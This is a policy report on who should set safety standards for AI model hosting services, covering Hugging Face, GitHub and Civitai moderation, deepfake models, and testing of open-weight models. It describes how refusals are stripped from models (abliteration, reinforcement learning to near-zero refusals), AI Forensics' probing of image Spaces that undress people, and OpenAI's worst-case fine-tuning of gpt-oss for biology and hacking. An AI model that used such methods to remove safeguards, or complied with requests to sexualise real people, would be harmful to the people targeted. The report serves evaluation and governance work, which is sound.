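# Who Should Set the Safety Standards That Decide Whether a Hosting Service May Distribute an AI Model

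## Model hosts and the standards they would apply

A model host is an online service that stores AI models uploaded by other people and offers them for download, online use, or both. Hugging Face is the best known. GitHub, mainly a site for sharing software code, also carries models. Civitai specialises in models that generate images, and ModelScope is a Chinese service run by Alibaba. Each host decides which models to carry largely by its own rules. A government, an industry body or a standards organisation could write a common safety standard for all hosts, and this report is about which of these should do so.

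In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. He said the platform had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and more than 200,000 companies. One tester working 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years to spend an hour on each model. Nvidia expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department is examining whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of models and data to Hugging Face, so it would own the service that judges its own releases.

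### Weights, copies and derivatives

A host mostly stores model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Anyone who holds the weights has the trained model without paying to develop it again.

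Many developers keep their weights private and let customers send requests to a model running on the company's own servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", which is usually an overstatement. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so a user can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for a safety standard because a person needs them to use or change the model.

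Nobody can recall a model once users have downloaded it. One typed command copies a model from Hugging Face to the user's computer, as Hugging Face's *Downloading models* shows, and with suitable hardware the user can then run it without further contact with the host. A host can delete its own copy, and Bengio and colleagues think that this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but copies on private machines remain and can be uploaded elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that some were then re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Flaws are also harder to fix after a download. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people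 switch to it.

People also modify the models they copy, and the result is called a derivative. They may train a model further on new examples (fine-tuning), merge it with a second model, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Most of the value of open weights comes from these changes. Meditron, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama model that its makers fine-tuned for medicine. But the same access lets people remove a model's safeguards. An abliterated model is a derivative that has lost its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small and apparently harmless fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. A host therefore cannot assume that a good test result for an original model also holds for its derivatives.

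### What a host can see and control

Hosts sit in the middle of a chain. Developers train a model and release its weights, hosts make the files available, adapters turn them into derivatives, application builders put the results into products, and users work with those products. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, written by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang for the non-profit Partnership on AI after an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, maps a similar chain and stresses that it is not a straight line. An adapter who downloads a model often uploads the derivative to the same host, which must then make a second decision, this time about a model the original developer never saw.

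For example, several parties can act against sexual images of real people made without their consent, but no single party's measures are sufficient. Developers can screen such material out of the training data, adapters can add filters, hosts can take down models tailored to producing it, application builders can detect it and let users report it, and social networks can limit its spread.

Srikumar and colleagues divided fifteen safety measures among these groups. They gave hosts a leading role in five: moderating the models they carry, running channels for incident reports, enforcing their terms of use, setting policies for withdrawing models, and publishing transparency reports. Hosts shared responsibility for all of these except moderation. They assigned safety evaluation to developers, with support from adapters and application builders. This was the view of one early workshop, but it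 shows that a standard requiring hosts to test every upload would go far beyond what people in the field then expected of them.

What a host can do also depends on whether it runs models or only stores them. Srikumar and colleagues give GitHub as an example of a service that shares files, Civitai as one that runs models for its users, and Hugging Face as one that does both. (Civitai offers downloads as well, so in practice it belongs with Hugging Face.)

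A host that only stores files learns very little about how people use a model after downloading it. Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers without receiving information from the user, according to its *Models Download Stats*. The daily totals include repeat downloads by the same person, so they do not show how many people downloaded a model. Publishers on its top business plan can buy more detailed, anonymous logs, but these do not show what anyone did with the model either. The host has more control over uploaders than downloaders because uploaders need an account, which it can suspend.

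A host that runs models is in a stronger position because every request and answer passes through machines that it or its partners operate. It could watch for misuse, filter outputs and cut off users, but whether it does depends on its policies. According to Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance*, the company does not store the requests it passes to outside companies that run models for its users, or the responses, and it keeps debugging logs for at most 30 days. The outside companies have their own data policies. Storing so little is good for privacy, but it leaves Hugging Face with little to examine if someone later reports harm.

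### The decisions open to a host

People tend to discuss hosting as a choice between carrying a model and banning it. In practice there are several steps in between.

| Hosting decision | What the host does | Who can still get the model there |
|---|---|---|
| List freely | Shows the model in search and offers the files | Anyone |
| Label | Adds a warning or an audience tag | Anyone |
| Ask for changes | Asks the uploader to alter the model or its description | Anyone, unless the host suspends access meanwhile |
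| Gate | Makes users identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval | Users who meet the conditions |
| Hide | Drops the model from rankings, search or recommendations | Anyone who knows where to look |
| Refuse | Turns the model away before publication | Nobody |
| Remove or disable | Takes down a model already on offer | Nobody, though earlier copies survive |

Hugging Face's content policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, provides for most of these, and also for restricting interactions and for suspending or closing the uploader's account. Refusal before publication is the hardest to fit to the way these services work. Srikumar and colleagues considered a review of each model's documentation before upload, but noted that developers constantly revise their models and that a host that approves each upload starts to look like a publisher instead of a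 neutral platform. A host that both stores and runs models can also stop running a model while leaving its files up, or remove the files while still running the model.

On Hugging Face, the model's author controls gating, not the host. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes how the author switches it on and chooses the conditions. By default, the system approves every request automatically once the user has agreed to share a username and email address. An author who wants to screen people must choose manual approval, and can then ask for further details such as an employer, a country or an intended use. Meta does this with Llama. Its *Hugging Face* page explains that users fill in a form, accept the licence and wait for a review that can take a few days. Authors can also block users in the European Union, whom the system identifies by IP address. They can withdraw a person's access at any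 time, but that only stops new downloads.

"Gated" access can mean anything from a form that admits everyone to a real check on each applicant. A standard that required hosts to gate a risky model would achieve little unless it also specified who checks applicants and by what criteria. It would also shift the decision to gate a model from its authors to hosts.

### What a strict standard could cost

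Each step down that table takes some benefit away from legitimate users. Open weights let universities, small firms and public bodies build on systems they could not afford to train. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting a model to a minority language that commercial developers neglect, or tuning it for legal drafting or medical notes. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines and keep confidential data there. Outside researchers can test the model directly and may find flaws that its developer missed. Huang makes the commercial case that open models spread AI leadership across more companies and institutions. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that claim, but the point about training costs does not depend on it.

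The monetary value of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and relied on related evidence, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects that GitHub counted in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. The benefits also depend heavily on the model. Among the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but a rule that treated all ten alike would either burden the small models without improving safety or be too lenient on the large ones.

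### What to test, how much risk to accept, and who decides

A safety standard for hosts has to specify which tests a model must undergo before a host distributes it, and how much risk is acceptable given the results. It also matters who has the authority to decide each of these. Arguments about open-weight models often confuse these three questions.

Two hosts could run the same test of how much a model helps a beginner with dangerous laboratory work, get the same score, and still make opposite decisions about distributing the model because they disagree about how much help is too much. Better testing will not resolve that disagreement. Hosts that agree on the limit may also reach opposite decisions if one tests the model as uploaded and the other first fine-tunes away its safeguards. The second method is better for open weights, and I think it is the only defensible one if the concern is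 deliberate misuse, because a determined user can do the same fine-tuning.

 Bengio and colleagues likewise say that open-weight models need testing beyond the methods established for closed ones, because bad actors can remove the protections.

How much risk to accept is a judgement about values. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk, but that even this depends on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. One common approach is to consider only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Small additions can still add up over many releases.

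The authority to set these standards need not lie with one body. A laboratory can measure a model's skill at virology but has no special standing to decide how much danger the public should bear. A parliament has that standing but would probably design a poor virology test. In 2024 Srikumar and colleagues observed that nobody had yet spelled out the risk thresholds that might weigh against an open release. A year later Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for such releases, so one company could freely publish a model that another would judge too dangerous to release.

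There are three candidates for the job of standard setter:

- **Governments** can bind every host within their jurisdiction and punish those that disobey, and elected ones can claim a public mandate for choosing a level of risk. Their laws stop at the border, while downloads do not.
- **Industry bodies** are organisations of companies, sometimes with outside members, that agree on voluntary practices. They have technical knowledge close at hand, but their members have a stake in the answer and a host can decline to join.
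- **Standards organisations**, such as the international body ISO and the European CEN-CENELEC, write technical standards by a formal consensus procedure. They are practised at specifying how to test a product, and their standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

If none of them acts, each host will continue to decide alone which models to distribute. It will choose its own tests, if it runs any, and its own limit. An uploader rejected by one host can try another.

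## How hosts decide under their own rules

Hosts generally publish models before checking them. Software scans the uploaded files for malicious code, but staff usually look at a model only after someone complains. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) examined how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai moderate what they host. They observed that anyone could open an account and share powerful models with "virtually no policy constraints". All three companies have revised their rules since then.

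### From upload to appeal

The uploader has the first duty. Hugging Face requires users to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that the content could be used" for making child abuse or pro-terrorist material. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, labels this a duty of Australian users. Civitai promised in 2023 that staff would approve some models before publication. According to Gorwa and Veale, Civitai seemed to do this only when the uploader had tagged the model as representing a real person or a minor. Someone making child abuse imagery is unlikely to add such a tag.

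Hugging Face then scans the files with a tool from the security firm Protect AI and shows people the result before they download, according to a guide by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan checks for code that would attack the downloader's computer, and it can miss some. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a November campaign in which one malicious upload drew no warning, although Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day. Even a perfect scan of this kind would pass a model that gives effective advice on breaking into a hospital's network, because the file doesn't harm the person who opens it.

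Most other problems reach the host through complaints. Users can report a model openly on its community page or write to Hugging Face privately. Open reports must themselves obey the content policy, according to ConductAtlas. Hugging Face said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it wanted uploaders and users to resolve conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary". That may work for a licence dispute, but it works badly for a woman whose photograph a stranger has fed into an image tool, since she probably does not know that the tool exists. In July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan, writing on behalf of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, asked Hugging Face how such a person could notify the company.

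When Hugging Face staff review a model, they consider where it came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. The company introduced these criteria in June 2023. It posts some of its decisions publicly. In *Illegal or restricted content*, an employee, no-mad, told the owner of a Space (an app that runs a model in the browser) that staff had flagged it after a private report about images in its gallery. The owner could still edit the Space. To get it reinstated, the owner could remove the images or add guardrails, then reply to the message.

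In another case, no-mad had received several reports and told the owner that, as provider of the service, they were "responsible for ensuring that it stays within the limits of the law". In both cases, staff asked for guardrails but let the owner choose them.

An uploader who disagrees with a decision can email a complaint to Hugging Face or go to a certified out-of-court dispute settlement body. ConductAtlas points out that Hugging Face's policy sets no notice period for account suspensions and no deadline for answering complaints. GitHub also offers appeals and tries to contact the owners of security projects that it restricts.

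### What the current rules forbid

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026. The company bans all sexual content involving minors and any sexual content created "without explicit consent". It also bans "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Content in any of these categories is "subject to immediate action".

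Hugging Face can also moderate content that is not on its own list. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* reproduces a clause saying the company "may also moderate other types of Content in response to evolving challenges" as machine learning advances. The clause gives no criteria for using this power, so an uploader cannot tell from the policy which models are safe from removal.

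GitHub's more detailed rule on AI tools bans projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" making child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexually explicit media of people who have not consented. Staff judge each project in context and can look at its configuration, marketing, documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give users. A disclaimer at the top of the page is therefore not enough to keep a project from being banned.

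GitHub is much more permissive about hacking tools. It allows "dual-use content", which serves defenders as well as attackers, and assumes that people who post it mean well. Its acceptable use policies prohibit content that "directly supports unlawful active attack or malware campaigns that are causing technical harms". If abuse of a dual-use project becomes very widespread, GitHub may require users to log in to access it, temporarily where possible, and it removes projects only as a last resort.

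Civitai's most important rules concern real people. In 2023 it announced that "portraying real people in any mature or suggestive context is strictly prohibited", but it still hosted models trained to imitate celebrities. Since May 2025 it has banned all models of real people.

Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a host can judge: what the developer intended, what misuse the host knows about, and what the model can do. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Hugging Face's ban on content "designed" for attacks depends on intent. GitHub's rule on hacking tools depends mostly on knowledge of an actual attack. Hugging Face also applies a capability test, requiring uploaders to consider what their content "could be used" for, but only for child abuse and terrorism.

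Intent is easier to judge than misuse or capability, because a moderator can often infer it from a model's title and description. To judge the other two, a host has to monitor events elsewhere or test the model.

### Where the rules came from

Hugging Face had no content policy covering models when its first big controversy began in the summer of 2022. Its terms let it remove anything at its "sole discretion". Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had trained a chatbot on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He let it post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Three days later the chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let lay people try it. Staff eventually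 blocked it completely because they could find no licence or gating that would restrict it to research.

That August Hugging Face published a policy with clear rules for comments, but for models it only invited public discussion. In June 2023 it published a list of restricted content that applied to models. Its cyberattack rule in 2023 banned content that generated code "designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorized access". The current rule applies "designed" to the uploaded content itself, and a separate rule bans generating malicious code.

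GitHub's tolerance of hacking tools comes in large part from a dispute with security researchers. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed demonstration code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws. But researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists, and some suspected that GitHub was serving its parent company's interests. GitHub drafted a rule against malware that supports ongoing attacks, consulted its users, and adopted a narrower rule against attackers using its servers to deliver malware.

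GitHub had already faced a similar dispute in 2020, when it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, at the request of the US recording industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against such requests.

GitHub became stricter about sexual deepfakes. In 2019 it removed copies of an app that made women in photographs appear nude. It cited its acceptable use policy, although its guidelines then covered pornographic content and did not mention tools for making it. Gorwa and Veale still found copies on the site in autumn 2023. GitHub's current rule covers such AI tools, but GitHub still has to find the copies to enforce it.

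Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff told users that they had copied their terms of service from a standard text and that "none of us are lawyers". After users complained about sexual images and young-looking subjects, it published detailed rules in mid-2023, and that November it extended them to images generated on the site. It reportedly had fewer than ten employees to enforce these rules, and it hosted tens of thousands of models. In 2024 it launched a private storage feature that weakens its own removals by letting users keep a model after Civitai has deleted it.

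Each host wrote its rules in response to the problems it faced. GitHub had to deal with angry security researchers and Civitai with pornography, so they became strict about different things.

### Sexual deepfakes and weak enforcement

Researchers have found large numbers of models that break these rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, searched the names, descriptions and tags of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face and identified almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai. These models had been downloaded just under 15 million times in total. About 96% of them targeted women, and many were openly presented as tools for making sexual imagery without consent.

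This method shows what uploaders advertised but not what downloaders made, and some people presumably used the celebrity models for harmless pictures. It also misses any model with an innocuous name. But the hosts had the same names and tags as the researchers, so they could have found the most blatant models with a text search.

In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics examined Hugging Face Spaces, tools that need no download. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) took up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video, nearly 500 in all according to the Joint Economic Committee letter. Only 3% contained any check on the output, and none checked the requests or pictures users submitted. A check built into the underlying model would not appear in a Space's code, so they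 also tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, asking each in one plain sentence to undress an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

To measure demand, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face for a week. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 distinct submissions, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the submitted picture, and 95% of those people were women. Of all the sexual requests, 6.7%, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.

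The researchers seem too confident in calling 73% a lower bound on the grounds that they had not advertised the Spaces as sexual. Every request failed, so some users may have tried again in different words, and a week on a few experimental Spaces cannot represent the whole platform. A second language model sorted the requests, and people checked only a sample. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The absence of safeguards is the stronger finding, and it does not depend on these percentages.

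Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopt, and said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and what review a Space went through before the public could use it.

AI Forensics answered the technical claim with a prototype in August. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a system that sends test pictures to image-editing Spaces, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face is still recognisably the same. The paper reports that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use a common framework that lets software query them automatically. The system found several Spaces that could undress people in pictures. It relies on an arbitrary threshold for facial similarity, and it cannot detect a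 tool that makes images of a celebrity without an input picture.

Hugging Face could find the worst Spaces by periodically testing the popular ones, and it could hide those that fail. This would not require inspecting every request inside third-party code, which the prototype does not prove the company could do.

### Models that have only lost their refusals

Cyberattack models raise a harder question about hosts' rules. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". That is only about 0.2% of its models, but uploaders choose the tags, so the true number may be higher.

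In early October Hugging Face took down an abliterated model that its uploader had marketed for "offensive cyber". It left up other abliterated models by the same person, including one that users can download after accepting conditions. It also left up models that other uploaders advertised for offensive security work. The makers of one of these said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

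The company bans content "designed" to gain unauthorised access. Does that cover a model that has only lost its refusals?

There is a reasonable case for restricting models whose refusals have been removed. Removing refusals is deliberate and mainly makes a model comply with harmful requests. In September Anthropic found that one leading open-weight model could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, called a collection of such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but hosting the altered models makes them available to everyone.

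On the other side, an abliterated model has no particular purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, said that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". Security testers attack systems with the owner's permission and need software that will help, so even a model sold for "offensive" work may have honest customers. Such a model could also write exploits before anyone removed its refusals. If "designed to" meant "able to", Hugging Face would have to remove the original models too, along with many ordinary coding assistants. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

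On an ordinary reading, Hugging Face's ban does not cover a general model that has only lost its refusals. It more plausibly covers a model whose maker advertises it for ransomware, and Hugging Face has not explained why some of those remain on the site. The ban on content that "attempts to" generate malicious code does not settle whether general models without refusals are prohibited, because a model generates code only when a user prompts it. Hugging Face could use its discretionary clause to remove all abliterated models, but that would be a new policy, and it should announce it as one.

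A rule based on design also favors uploaders who hide a model's purpose. An uploader can delete the word "offensive" from a model's name without changing its weights. The image editors that AI Forensics tested pose the same problem, because a general photo editor may undress people as readily as a tool that advertises it. Only a test of what the model does would treat the two alike, and someone would then have to decide which results are unacceptable.

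### Payment companies as rule-makers

The largest recent change in any of these policies was Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media reported that the ban resulted from pressure by payment processors, which are companies that know little about AI models. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before deleting the models, and users began organising to save copies as soon as it hinted at the change. Years of press investigations and Civitai's own rule against suggestive pictures of real people had not led to a ban.

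Suppliers had pressured Civitai before. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that the cloud company OctoML ended its contract with Civitai after an investigation into images on the site that could count as child pornography. Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and looked for another provider.

Gorwa and Veale had expected that if hosts refused to moderate, governments and campaigners would put pressure on the services those hosts depend on, including payments. Such pressure works quickly, and in this case it forced a host to close an obvious gap. But a payment company acts in its own commercial interests and has no public mandate to decide which models people may share. Its leverage also depends on how a host earns money. Civitai sells things to individual users, so it needs card payments more than a host with large corporate backers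 does. A payment company that dislikes controversy could just as easily push a host into removing lawful work, and the uploader would have nobody to appeal to.

### Inconsistency between hosts, within one host and over time

Two hosts can reach different decisions about nearly the same software. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked GitHub to remove programs that imitated the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, because they broke Chinese law. GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that made Xi sing, citing a component's licence that prohibited political use. An abliterated model sold for cyberattacks would probably break Hugging Face's rule on design, but could stay on GitHub until someone used it in an attack. A common standard could fix such inconsistencies, but only if hosts interpreted it the same way.

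Hugging Face also applied its own rules inconsistently to the singing models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that equivalent models of President Joe Biden stayed online, even though a Hugging Face co-founder's reasons for the removal included the site's ban on impersonation without consent. In July 2025, after a journalist sent the company a list of models made for sexual deepfakes, it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A new standard would do little about this, because Hugging Face already had a rule against the models it left up. The company needs enough staff to search for similar models when it removes one, and a public record of its reasons so that others can point out models it missed.

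Hosts also change their decisions over time. GitHub put a popular face-swapping tool behind a login in 2018 and seems to have dropped the requirement in 2019. Civitai hosted models made to depict real people for more than two years before banning them. Some change is good, since a model that looked alarming in 2022 may be trivial compared with what anyone can download now, and hosts should consider new evidence of abuse. But hosts often do not say what evidence led them to change a decision, so uploaders cannot tell whether a host reconsidered carefully or reacted to bad publicity.

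## What a standard must contain before a host can apply it

Hugging Face bans content "designed" to break into computer systems, but its policy does not explain how staff should decide whether content was designed for that purpose. If a common standard had the same gap, each host would fill it in its own way. A standard must contain seven things before a host can apply it without improvising.

| Part | What it settles | What a host must decide alone if it is missing |
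|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models the standard covers | Whether to check small models, image models or derivatives |
| Harm | Which danger the standard addresses | What to look for |
| Limit | How much ability or risk is too much | Its own cut-off |
| Test | How to measure a model against the limit | Its own tasks, tools and number of attempts |
| Evidence | Whose results count, and for which exact file | Whether to believe the uploader |
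| Action | What the host does with a model over the limit | Anything from a warning label to removal |
| Retesting | Which changes cancel an earlier result | Whether a derivative inherits its parent's pass |

Hosts can apply a judgement about acceptable risk only once someone has turned it into a result that a tester can observe. The test depends on the harm. A tester can check whether an image editor undresses people by submitting pictures, but that doesn't measure whether a language model can help someone grow a virus. One standard can cover both harms if it sets a separate limit and test for each.

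### A vague rule and a precise one

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a vague limit for biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition, under which a model has "High" capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that allows them to create known biological threats. Counterfactual uplift is the help a person gets from the model beyond what they could have found without it. The definition identifies a harm and the people who might cause it, but it doesn't specify how much uplift is "meaningful" or which test would show it.

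OpenAI's o3 model shows how much the definition leaves to judgement. According to a review by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI still classed it as below High. OpenAI may have been right, but a host with only the definition could have classed o3 either way. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". It later said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them. A single company can work this way because one group of people makes every decision, but separate hosts would each reach their own judgement.

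For comparison, here is an invented rule that fills in all seven parts:

> To limit help with biological weapons, a host must refuse any general language model that was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and scores above 54% on version 2 of ProtocolQA. The score is the average of ten runs, taken after an independent laboratory has removed the model's refusals and spent $1 million training it further in biology. The laboratory's report must identify the exact file. The result expires after twelve months, or when someone uploads a version with substantial new training.

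ProtocolQA is a real test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions, and the 80th-percentile expert in OpenAI's comparison scored 54% on it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶.

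A host could apply this rule without knowing any biology, and its precision would make decisions repeatable, but those decisions could still be wrong. The rule would not cover a model trained with slightly less computing power, and finding errors in a protocol is only one of the skills that someone making a weapon would need.

If the rule omitted any of these details, hosts would have to improvise again. METR reports that an early version of ProtocolQA overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI had to fix it and rerun every model. If the rule did not specify the test version, a host still using the old one would refuse models that its competitors accept. The number of runs matters too. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several percentage points wide on some tests, so a model near the limit could pass one time and fail the next.

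A standard must specify what hosts have to do as well as which models it covers. If it required hosts only to "take appropriate measures" for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, they would agree on which models it covered, provided developers disclosed how much computing they used. But one host might add a warning label while another refused to distribute the model.

### Testing what a capable user could make of a model

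The most important detail in the invented rule is the requirement to train the model further before testing it. A company that keeps its weights private can test its product as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. But users of an open-weight model can switch off the filters and train away the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers can only hope to make such tampering harder.

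Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the "upper envelope" of what its weights make possible. Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in rules it can live with. They distinguish four kinds of user:

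- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build software around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise and computing power rival the original developer's.

It makes sense to test for the most capable of these, even though nearly everyone who downloads a model is an ordinary user, because ordinary users can download versions that more skilled people have already stripped of their safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original repositories of uncensored models and 8,164 redistributions. It also cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests and the top 5% of producers accounted for 60% of the models.

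This argument has limits. Tse and colleagues accept that the largest models need so much computing power to run and modify that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A standard should therefore specify the adversary it is meant to guard against, including the adversary's budget, because "worst case" is otherwise as vague as "meaningful uplift".

### OpenAI's worst-case study

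OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, all OpenAI employees, tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

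They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. First they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find mistakes that o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. They included the last task because early experiments had shown that gpt-oss lagged furthest behind experts there. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

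One biology test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned model beat them. A host that tested only the released version would not have learned that fine-tuning could raise the model's score above the experts'.

The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open-weight model at the time.

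The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. Attacks on simulated networks require a long chain of steps, and every model failed at them every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

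According to the gpt-oss model card, which was published with the model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned version did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI released the model. Wallace and colleagues thought it might add slightly to the biological risk from other open models.

The study may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues used limited training data and basic software tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models they compared it with, so the study probably overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was.

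OpenAI also judged its own product against a limit it had not published. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, its request for clear criteria, as only partially addressed. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, could propose only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. A host that accepts a "reviewed" result needs to know what the reviewer examined.

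The cybersecurity findings are now badly out of date as a guide to open-weight models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from that February. In October, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A finding that a model adds little to what is already available can go out of date within a year, because other models change what is available. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned developers to consider absolute risk too.

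### How much testing to demand

Few developers test their open models this way. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing practices, which developers mostly designed for closed models, miss the distinct risks of open weights. They proposed evaluation approaches suited to open models and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled approaches one to four, and most fulfilled none.

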